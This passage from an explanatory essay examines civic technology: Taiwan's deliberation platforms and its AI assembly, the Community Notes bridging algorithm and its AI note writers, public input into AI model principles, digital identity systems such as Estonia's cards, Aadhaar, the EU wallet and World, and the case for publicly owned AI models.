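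vTaiwan never really recovered. In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang count 28 cases in total, so if that and the earlier count are both right, vTaiwan took on about two more between 2018 and 2024. It relied on volunteers, had no legal mandate, and had lost its initial advantage, a government that had just seen its parliament occupied.

A government platform called Join did better. By 2018, nearly five million of Taiwan's 23 million people were on it. If a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, any agency that has agreed to take part must publicly explain, point by point, why it accepts or rejects the proposal, but the agency can still refuse. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers and people who commit sexual assault or child abuse. They came to agree on ideas for preventing these crimes, such as alcohol locks in cars.

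American state and local governments have begun to use similar methods. In early 2025 Warren County, Kentucky, used Polis to ask people in and around Bowling Green how the area should prepare for 25 years of growth. Nearly 8,000 people submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes in about a month. More than half of the ideas won at least 80 per cent agreement. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to sort the results. Under Engaged California, a state programme launched the same year, officials asked people affected by the Los Angeles wildfires what they wanted from the recovery.

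Such high agreement is encouraging in a country as divided as the United States, but it partly reflects what the organisers asked. A resident could approve of more medical specialists, better roads and new parks without deciding which of them to pay for. People also chose whether to take part. In both places, elected officials kept control of the budget and did not have to follow the advice.

### Taiwan's assembly on AI and the law on scam advertisements

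In 2024 Taiwan held a citizens' assembly whose participants were randomly selected rather than volunteers. Fraudsters were using deepfakes of well-known people to advertise fake investments, and Tang has since credited the assembly with the solution. In Tang's account, more than 85 per cent of the participants were happy with a package of three measures, the rest could live with it, and the advertisements were regulated by law two months later. Tang also reports that deepfake investment scams then fell by more than 94 per cent and describes the problem as "all but solved".

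According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, officials sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers and got 1,760 usable replies. They chose participants who matched the population by sex, age and region, and on 23 March, 447 people met online in 44 groups. Even so, fewer than one in a hundred of those invited had sent a usable reply, so the participants were probably not representative in their interest in the subject.

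The topic was how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. According to the ministry's summary, some participants wanted platforms to regulate themselves, while others wanted strict standards, heavy fines and the suspension of harmful AI systems. Although the topic was much broader than fraud, the ministry linked the results to a draft anti-fraud law that would, among other things, require advertising platforms to keep out fraudulent content and disclose deepfakes.

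The day before the assembly, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that the interior ministry was already drafting that law. A Ministry of Justice page shows that the government had adopted an anti-fraud strategy in 2022 and had recently amended five other laws. The cabinet approved the draft on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly, which may be what Tang means by two months. The act took effect on 31 July. The assembly can't have been the origin of the whole law, but it may have strengthened the rules on advertising or made them easier to pass.

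The act clearly changed what platforms did. Communicate Online's *Meta Devised 'Playbook' to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals* reports that Meta began verifying financial advertisers in Taiwan after regulators warned of fines larger than its local profits. According to the Taipei Times (2025), a journalist who tried to place test scam advertisements on Meta's platforms found Taiwan and Singapore off limits because both require verification.

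The size of the fall in fraud is less certain. Tang attributes the 94 per cent figure to official sources, but has applied it to deepfake investment scams in one talk and to impersonation advertisements in another. Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that quotes a Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents, reports that in Meta's own tests verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29 per cent in the countries concerned. Both figures could be right, since deepfakes of celebrities are only one kind of scam and the tests measured the immediate effect. But the problem isn't solved. TikTok alone removed 45,063 scam advertisements between late 2025 and early 2026 after reports from the authorities, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Meta's analysts also found that its systems often showed the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead, so part of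 the harm avoided in Taiwan moved to other countries.

The participants seem to have got much of what they wanted in the anti-fraud law, but the government wanted it too. Their influence would be easier to judge from how the government handles a proposal it had not already planned, such as the anonymous digital ID for every platform user that the participants leaned towards.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

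Community Notes lets the volunteers who write and rate its notes make a small but real decision. They rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and their ratings determine whether everyone on X sees it.

When Twitter, as X was then called, started the pilot in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be "helpful". Political allies could push each other's notes over that line. In March 2022 the company switched to a bridging formula, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out as follows:

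predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software uses only the ratings. It finds the leniency, quality and viewpoint values that best reproduce them, and the quality value determines whether the software displays a note. Viewpoints are positions on a line with zero in the middle, and in practice they match the political left and right quite closely.

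Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1, an unhelpful one as 0, and the overall mean is 0.5. The raters have average leniency and viewpoints of either +1 or −1. If both sides find a note helpful, the formula produces a rating of 1 for everyone only if the note's quality is 0.5 and its viewpoint is 0. If the +1 side finds it helpful and the −1 side doesn't, the formula attributes all the support to viewpoint. The note gets a quality of 0 and a viewpoint of 0.5, because 0.5 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 and 0.5 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0.

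A note is harder to score when only the +1 side has voted, because many combinations of quality and viewpoint add up to the required 0.5. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains that the software penalises large quality values five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. In this example, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is a quality of about 0.08 and a viewpoint of about 0.42. X's main test requires a quality of at least 0.40, so the note stays hidden until people on the other side support it too.

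Polis and Community Notes pursue the same aim differently. Polis sorts people into separate groups and multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, while Community Notes places everyone on a continuous scale and subtracts the part of their ratings that their viewpoints can explain. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compare the ratings before and after the switch and conclude that it made them less polarised.

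### Accurate, late and often missing

The notes that X displays are usually accurate. In a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97 per cent entirely accurate. Authoritative sources on vaccines are easy to find, so the figure may be lower for notes about war or party politics. In X's own experiment, people who saw a note on a post were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the post.

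The best independent estimate of the effect comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each post that got a note with a weighted average of posts that did not, chosen to match its growth before the note appeared. Notes reduced later reposts by 46.1 per cent but reposts over a post's whole life by only 11.6 per cent, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

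Laprevotte puts the average delay between a post and its note at 26 hours. The formula itself is partly responsible. To avoid publishing notes on the strength of a few early votes, it in effect starts each one with about nine ratings of zero. A note's quality score is then roughly

average support × k/(k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings and "average support" is what remains after the formula has allowed for leniency and viewpoint. With an average of 0.5, a note needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. With an average of 0.6 it needs 18. Many notes never get that far because volunteers move on to newer posts. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that passed every other main test and found that a third would qualify if they received more ratings like the ones they already had.

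He proposes publishing a note as soon as its support matches or exceeds, on eight measures, that of several notes X has already published. He replayed ten months of ratings and found that this rule would have published almost 36,000 additional notes, which raters liked about as much as the notes that only X's formula published. But the notes that both systems chose would have appeared only 0.9 hours earlier at the median. On a real platform, people would also try to exploit the new rule.

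Most misleading posts never get a visible note. X publishes about 9 per cent of the notes that volunteers propose, and Meta, which adopted a similar system in 2025 when it ended professional fact-checking in the United States, publishes 6 per cent. Because publication requires agreement between opponents, the system tends to fail on divisive claims, where a democracy might need notes most. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that 74 per cent of accurate notes on misleading posts about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. The most annotated post in the paper's own data was Donald Trump's police photograph with the caption "Election Interference". It attracted 90 notes, but the two sides could not agree on any of them.

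It also lets anyone who can imitate a side block notes. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 per cent of raters could keep helpful notes hidden. Studies reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues also found 13 per cent more anger and 16 per cent more moral outrage in the replies after a note appeared.

Volunteers may also write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but X never displays these to the public, however many votes they receive. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts whose accuracy users had questioned by asking Grok, X's AI assistant. Only 3.3 per cent of the posts displayed a note. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51 per cent of the posts true. Grok makes mistakes, so this share is approximate, but it suggests that about half of these posts were accurate. Community Notes can therefore help when a recording is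 forged, but not when someone dismisses a genuine recording as fake, which is known as the liar's dividend.

### AI writes the notes and people vote

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, a single system built by X's own team wrote 52 per cent of visible notes, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X employees who work on Community Notes. The paper also reports that the number of notes displayed each day has grown by 86 per cent since AI writers joined.

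Raters find AI-written Community Notes at least as helpful as human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI-written notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026, but the AI and human writers did not cover the same posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI's notes more helpful on average, though the difference was smallest on the right. X still displayed only 13 per cent of the AI's notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. X made posts available to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI's notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

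Li and Bakker found little or no advantage for AI on posts about AI-generated content, the forgeries voters might most want help with. The AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, where it could cite established sources. R Street found that AI note writers often relied on Reuters, the BBC and professional fact-checkers. If platforms use Community Notes as a reason to stop paying fact-checkers, as Meta did in the United States, both people and AI will have less to cite.

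Raters have kept their power over individual notes. X's AI note writer depends on them, since the company trained it on notes that people had found helpful, and it withdraws proposals that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. But the choice of what to put to a vote has moved from thousands of volunteers to a few operators, above all X itself. On 42 per cent of the posts that displayed a note in June, only AI had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people were content with the AI's note, but it could also mean that volunteers have stopped writing notes because software usually proposes one first.

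The company alone decides how Grok answers users, and Community Notes raters have no say. Grok's answers reach many more of the people who doubt a post than notes do. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok answered about thirty questions for every questioned post that displayed a note.

X also controls the voting rules. The code and data are public, so outsiders can notice a change, but they can't prevent one. The volunteers therefore have power over one narrow decision, made thousands of times a month, and only for as long as X's owner allows it. In February 2025 the owner, Elon Musk, complained that governments and the traditional media were gaming Community Notes and said he would fix it.

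### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies began to seek public advice on their models in 2023. Anthropic trains its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to evaluate and revise its own answers. For Collective Constitutional AI, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write and vote on principles using Polis. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis identified two groups among the participants. Anthropic kept the statements that both groups supported, merged similar ones and rewrote them as training instructions.

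The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and tended to describe what a model should do rather than what it should avoid. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. These results are evidence that a company can train a model on principles chosen by the public without making it worse.

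The public had little influence on the product, though. Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude and, when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, announced that it had added a principle on disability rights from the experiment. In January 2026 it replaced the constitution with a far longer document that its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. The new text explains the company's reasoning, which makes it easier to criticise, but the public had no vote on it.

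In 2023, OpenAI held a competition called Democratic Inputs to AI and gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to deliberate on how AI should behave. It said in advance that the results would not be binding. One team included vTaiwan. The projects produced prototypes of video deliberation, opinion mapping and methods for turning people's values into rules. OpenAI then set up a small team to continue the work.

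In August 2025 that team published the results of a larger exercise. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The preferences mostly matched the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and explained why it had rejected or postponed others. For example, it rejected a change that would have let its models tailor political messages to individuals, because of the risk of large-scale manipulation.

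That refusal was probably right, given how persuasive chatbots can be, and it shows why a company might not want to be bound by a survey. It also shows that OpenAI was in charge. The company chose the questions, the participants and the method of comparison, and decided which disagreements mattered. Participants got a better hearing than most customers do, including written reasons similar to those Taiwanese agencies give on Join. Unlike Join's petitioners, however, they did not choose the subject.

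A company that wanted to give the public power could promise in advance to adopt any principle that won, say, 70 per cent approval in every major group, unless it was unlawful or failed a published safety test. An independent body could choose the questions and a random sample of users to answer them. Outsiders could then check whether the company had kept its promise. The strongest objection is that a thousand people chosen by one company's contractor have no mandate to decide how software used by hundreds of millions should behave. Legislatures have a better claim, but they move slowly and each represents only one country. For now, companies still make the choices that are not made by raters, surveys or legislatures.

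## Observing public infrastructure in use: digital identity and publicly owned AI

Polis and Community Notes treat every account as one voice, so someone who runs a thousand convincing accounts can drown out hundreds of citizens. As a remedy, Taiwan's assembly on AI leaned towards giving every platform user an anonymous digital ID. Governments have run digital identity systems for more than twenty years, though few are anonymous. Some governments are also building their own AI models and computing centres, so that citizens and officials need not rely entirely on private ones.

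### Why one person is hard to count

An online vote may need to establish that someone is a person, is a citizen and has not already voted. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, test only whether the user is a person, and AI can solve them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) finds faults in most of the alternatives too. AI can fake a selfie with a driving licence, and fraudsters can get phone numbers and email addresses in bulk. Charging for accounts shuts out poorer users but barely deters a profitable fraud. Watermarks don't help if a network of fake accounts only reposts what real people wrote, because there is no AI-made content to detect.

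Secrets also work badly, as Allen and Weyl argue about the Social Security number. According to the *Identity and Personhood* chapter of *Plurality*, the United States created the number in the 1930s to run a new pension scheme, and by the 1960s many public offices and companies were asking for it. Americans use it both as an identifier, which is useful because many offices know it, and as a password, which is useful only if nobody else does. In 2017 hackers stole the numbers of about 145 million people from the credit bureau Equifax.

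Some Social Security numbers could be guessed even without a leak. In 2009 Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross used dates and places of birth to predict the first five digits. They succeeded at the first attempt for 44 per cent of the people in their sample born after 1988. The US government has assigned numbers randomly since 2011, but most adults still have an older one.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

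A bartender who checks a driving licence learns the customer's name, address and exact birthday, when all that matters is whether she is over 18. A website can learn less with the help of hashes, which are practically impossible to reverse:

1. The government gives a 40-year-old woman a random secret, hashes it 40 times and signs the final code.
2. Her phone hashes the secret 22 times and sends the result to the website, along with the signed code.
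3. The website hashes that result another 18 times. If it arrives at the signed code, she is at least 18.

A 17-year-old's signed code is only 17 hashes away from his secret, so he would have to reverse a hash to pass. The check doesn't reveal whether the woman is 18 or 80. But she shows the same signed code every time, so two websites can compare records and find that they have the same customer.

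A zero-knowledge proof can remove that trace. It convinces the website that a statement is true and gives away nothing else. In a basic version, the phone holds a secret number x and the website knows y = g^x, calculated in a form of arithmetic that makes it impractical to work out x from y. The phone picks a random number r and sends t = g^r. The website replies with a random number c, and the phone answers with s = r + cx. The website then checks that

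g^s = t × y^c

The two sides match because g^(r + cx) = g^r × (g^x)^c. The phone uses a new r each time, which hides x, and an impostor who doesn't know x can pass only by guessing c in advance. An age check uses the same method to prove a longer statement, that the phone holds a government-signed credential with a birth date at least 18 years ago. The phone reveals neither the date nor the signature. The proof covers only the credential, so a 15-year-old with his mother's unlocked phone may still pass.

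### One person, one account

A personhood credential proves that its holder is one real person, without revealing who that person is. Adler and colleagues require an issuer to give each person at most one. They also require that nobody can trace how people use their credentials, even if the issuer and websites share their records.

For example, the phone could hash a secret in the credential together with a website's name to produce a pseudonym. The same website always gets the same pseudonym, so each person can have only one account there and cannot return under a new name after a ban. Other websites get different pseudonyms and cannot link them to the same person. A zero-knowledge proof shows each site that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential.

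Adler and colleagues want people to have a choice of issuers. A person with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts on a site that accepts all five, which is far less dangerous than opening a thousand. A credential also doesn't stop its holder from posting AI-written text or selling the account. If credentials sold for a hypothetical 20 dollars each on the black market, 10,000 would cost a campaign 200,000 dollars. A rich campaign could afford that, but it would need 10,000 accomplices, any of whom might talk to a journalist.

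Several of the people who wrote the paper worked for OpenAI or Microsoft, which sell the technology that makes such credentials necessary. Their argument assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. The second assumption now needs qualifying. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer American post-quantum standards were unaffected. Identity cards stay in use for years, so whoever issues them needs a way to replace the cryptography inside them.

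### Estonia's cards and access logs

In 2017, researchers found that attackers could calculate the secret keys of about 760,000 Estonian identity cards from public information. Estonia has 1.3 million people, and nearly all residents have a card, which they use to sign contracts, see medical records and vote. The government judged an attack too expensive to be likely and allowed online voting in the local elections that October. In November it suspended the affected cards until their holders updated them, which many did from home. Nobody has shown that a criminal exploited the flaw, but voters had to take the experts' word that their ballots were safe, and the German Constitutional Court would not have accepted that reliance on experts.

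The system is federated, a choice that Digital Watch's *Digital identities* links to Estonia's Soviet past and its tradition of privacy. Each agency keeps its own database, and a network called X-Road carries signed and logged queries between them. For many of these databases, citizens can check online which offices have looked up their data. The data protection authority has fined police officers and health workers who looked people up out of curiosity.

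These logs deter nosy officials, but the public view leaves out some police and security searches. The card also identifies its holder to each service they use. New Design Congress' *The Digital Identity Event Horizon* argues that digital identity makes societies brittle. It questions a 2014 boast that Estonia had seen "no fraud in 12 years", made three years before the chip flaw emerged.

### Aadhaar's reach and the people it excludes

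India's Aadhaar system is far larger and more centralised. Enrolment agents photograph each resident and scan ten fingerprints and both irises. The issuing authority compares the scans with its database to rule out duplicates, then issues a twelve-digit number. An office can later send the authority a person's number and fingerprint to check whether they match. Aadhaar enrolled more than 1.1 billion people in less than seven years, according to the Center for Global Development's *Identification Revolution*. *Plurality* puts its coverage at more than 99 per cent of the population and attributes this partly to paying agents according to how many people they enrolled.

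Even when almost everyone has an Aadhaar number, some people can still lose the benefits it is supposed to deliver. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a subsidised food programme in the state of Jharkhand, where officials introduced compulsory fingerprint checks in randomly chosen areas first. The checks alone did not reduce theft, but they cut benefits by about 10 per cent for households that had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration cards. When the state began to use the fingerprint records to decide how much grain each shop received, theft fell sharply, but so did the amount households received.

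An earlier trial by the same researchers, in Andhra Pradesh, had gone much better. A different biometric card made welfare payments faster and reduced theft without shutting people out, and officials kept paying people who lacked a card. The two states and programmes differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a fallback for failed checks is very important. More than 800 million Indians get monthly rations, so a check that failed for one in a hundred would affect more than eight million people. Manual labourers are at particular risk because their work wears down their fingerprints.

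Aadhaar, India's nearly universal digital ID, doesn't establish citizenship. In June 2025 the Election Commission told many voters in Bihar to prove their eligibility again and left Aadhaar off its list of eleven acceptable documents. The draft electoral roll then omitted about 6.5 million names, including those of people who had died or moved. In September the Supreme Court ordered the commission to accept Aadhaar as proof of identity, though not of citizenship. Until then, having Aadhaar had done little to secure people's votes.

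A central system is easier to misuse. In 2018 a reporter for *The Tribune* paid 500 rupees for a login that revealed the name, address and photograph linked to any Aadhaar number. *Plurality* warns that administrators who constantly check biometrics can connect a person's activities in many parts of their life, and activists fear this could be used against India's Muslims. The Supreme Court restricted private companies' use of Aadhaar in 2018, but a year later parliament let banks and phone companies use it again with customers' consent.

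### The European wallet

To avoid a central database, the EU wants people to use a phone app that holds digital versions of their documents and lets them show only the necessary parts. Every member state was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had done so. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said in December that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. A country may therefore have a working app that has not passed the final tests.

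Privacy is the more serious problem. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported warnings from digital rights groups that the safeguards weren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. Cryptographers had raised a related objection in 2024. The planned design hid the parts of a document that a user did not want to show, but it relied on ordinary signatures, which can be used to trace the user, like the signed code in the hashing example. Issuing many single-use copies stops websites from matching their customers with one another's, but a website and the issuer can still match them by working together. Zero-knowledge proofs would prevent this, and European law encourages countries to use them but doesn't require it.

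The wallet is optional, which protects people who don't have a suitable phone or don't trust the app. That protection will weaken if banks and public offices close their counters once most customers have a wallet.

### World and its iris scans

World, a private scheme that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to found, comes closest to a global personhood credential. A metal sphere called an orb photographs a person's irises and converts their pattern into a code. The software compares the code with earlier ones to check that the person hasn't signed up before, then issues a World ID. The company says it splits and encrypts the codes so that nobody can recover them.

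World has many more members than verified people. In April 2025 it counted 26.1 million IDs, but Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* found that only 12.35 million belonged to people an orb had verified. In July 2026 Eightco (2026), an investor in the scheme, reported more than 39 million members and more than 18 million verified people, about one person in 450 worldwide. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists some uses of World ID, including confirming that a real person is behind a Tinder profile and selling concert tickets to people instead of bots.

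Several governments have objected to how World collects its scans. Colombia's data protection authority ordered the scheme to close in October 2025, when nearly two million people had registered there (Biometric Update, *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*). The order became final in June 2026 and requires World to delete the iris codes (Moss, 2026, *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation*). The authority found that people had not consented freely, because World had paid them for their scans, and that World had not clearly explained what the scans were for.

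Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, issued a formal warning, *Advertencia* (2026), before World reopened there. It thought that the iris codes could count as biometric data and that users did not seem to have full control of their data, because they could reach it only through the company's app. The warning concerned possible breaches and did not find that World had broken the law.

World and the regulators disagree about whether a split and encrypted iris code is still personal data. The Colombian authority says it is, as long as the system can single someone out. That objection would apply to any biometric scheme that admits each person only once. Cryptography can make the use of a credential untraceable, but the issuer still has to recognise repeat applicants.

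Strong privacy also makes accounts easier to sell. If World never scans a user's eyes again, it can't tell whether the person who enrolled is the one using the ID. Regular scans would limit these sales but make the scheme more intrusive.

| System | Coverage | Failures | Who can be shut out | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's ID card | Nearly all residents | Chip flaw in about 760,000 cards | People who can't use digital services | Officials whose searches the public log omits |
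| Aadhaar | More than 99% of Indians | Lost rations, illegal sale of access | People with worn fingerprints or unlinked ration cards | The central government |
| EU wallet | Three of 27 states in September 2026 | Missed deadline, traceable signatures | People without a suitable phone, if counters close | Issuers and websites that pool records |
| World | About 18 million verified people | Closure in Colombia, unverified IDs | People far from an orb or in countries that ban it | The company, buyers of accounts |

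### Do identity systems centralise power?

*Who Are You?* (2026) recalls that the US government used population registers to intern Japanese Americans, and argues that no government can make promises on behalf of its successors. The people with the best reasons to fear a register may also stay out of politics to avoid being registered, and so lose their say over how the government uses the register.

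The Netherlands had an unusually thorough population register when Germany invaded in 1940. The occupiers used it to find Jews, and about three-quarters of Dutch Jews were murdered, compared with about a quarter of those in France. The register explains only part of the difference, since the two occupations differed in many ways, but the Dutch resistance thought it important enough to attack registry offices. The register was on paper, so refusing to digitise does not remove the danger.

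An identity system also lets officials cut off a person's access to services that depend on it. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration entered more than 6,000 living immigrants in its register of deaths, which threatened their access to jobs, bank accounts and benefits. The government did this with an existing system, without biometrics or new technology. Zero-knowledge proofs hide what someone does with a credential, but they can't make an official issue one or stop an official from cancelling it, so they would not have protected these people.

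The objection is therefore strongest against a single compulsory number that gives access to everything, as in India. Estonia's separate databases and access logs reduce the risk, but these safeguards depend on courts and inspectors that a determined government could replace. Several competing issuers would reduce the risk further, because a person rejected by one could go to another. So does a paper alternative at a counter, which also helps people whose fingerprints scanners can't read.

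No country has yet combined untraceable credentials, several issuers and national coverage. Adler and colleagues mention British Columbia's Person Credential as one relevant project. Until someone tries the full combination on a large scale, its advantage over existing systems will remain theoretical. Governments could begin with uses where exclusion does little harm, such as limiting accounts on a consultation website, before making access to food or voting depend on it.

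### The case for publicly owned AI

Dependence on a single supplier is also the main worry about AI. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders want governments to develop models and offer them free or at cost, much as they built schools and highways. A public developer has no shareholders to satisfy, and voters can remove the politicians responsible for it. Schneier and Sanders expect public models to exist alongside private ones and set a minimum standard of openness that companies would have to match. They also argue that democratic governments shouldn't use secret, proprietary systems to make civic decisions.

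They admit that a government could build AI to oppress its own citizens, and that Americans are unlikely to trust a Chinese public model, or Chinese people an American one. The review *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* finds their remedies vague. It doubts that AI will be more equally available than other resources in the United States, where 26 million people lack high-speed broadband. It also questions the value of transparency when the engineers who build AI can't explain its output.

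Switzerland provides a partial answer with Apertus, a model that two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They published the model's parameters and training code and documented its training data, whereas most companies that release open-weight models keep their data secret. Journalists and rival researchers can therefore check what went into Apertus, although neither citizens nor engineers can simply read its 70 billion parameters. Once someone has downloaded a copy, no minister can secretly alter it or switch it off.

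### What public money buys

The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developers of Apertus compared its performance to that of Meta's 2024 Llama 3 models, which puts the first release more than two years behind the frontier of late 2026.

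Private spending is much larger. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists 2026 capital spending plans of about 220 billion dollars for Amazon, up to 205 billion for Alphabet, about 170 billion for Microsoft and up to 145 billion for Meta. These plans total as much as 740 billion dollars, or about two billion a day.

| Public programme | Budget | Time the four companies need to spend as much |
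|---|---|---|
| Grant for the Swiss AI Initiative, 2025–2028 | 20 million francs | About 18 minutes |
| Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer | 225 million pounds | About 3½ hours |
| US National AI Research Resource, as a federal task force proposed it in 2023 for six years | 2.6 billion dollars | About 31 hours |
| EU fund for AI "gigafactories", announced in 2025 | 20 billion euros | About 11 days |

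The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Much of the companies' money pays for data centres that serve customers, including some who don't use AI, and the Swiss grant doesn't include the cost of the supercomputer. Still, no public programme in the table could pay for a frontier model and the computers to offer it to a whole population. Democracies have also been slow to fund much cheaper alternatives. *Plurality*'s chapter *A Widening Gulf* reports that Mastodon, a non-profit competitor to X, had received only a few hundred thousand dollars in public support.

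Governments can save money by adapting a company's open-weight model. Singapore is one of the two countries that Schneier and Sanders praise for investing in public AI. In November 2025, its national programme released a model for Southeast Asian languages, adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore got a more capable model for its money, but it now relies on a Chinese company for the next version of the base model.

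### Is a weaker model still an alternative?

That depends on whether the user has an opponent. A town that wants to translate council minutes, sort residents' comments or explain a benefit form has none, so a two-year-old model may be good enough. Having that model to fall back on also gives the town bargaining power over its supplier, as a stock of paper ballots does, provided someone keeps the model running.

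A weaker model is much less useful against someone with a stronger one. Legislatures and auditors that scrutinise a president's or a company's AI would therefore still need access to the best private systems. Public computing centres can help even without a public frontier model, because independent auditors need somewhere to run their tests.

Companies' open-weight models already give ordinary users an alternative to closed models, and they are usually more capable than Apertus. A public model adds documented training data, support for languages that companies neglect, and an owner that can't withdraw it to protect a business. Apertus was trained on text in more than a thousand languages, including Romansh, which only tens of thousands of people speak. These benefits are modest, and they do little to reduce the power of the companies that own the leading models.

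If a government offered a free assistant to everyone, it would have to limit each person's use, because computing is expensive. Making users log in with a national ID would let officials record who had asked about debt, abortion or joining an opposition party. With personhood credentials, the government could enforce the same limit without learning who was asking.
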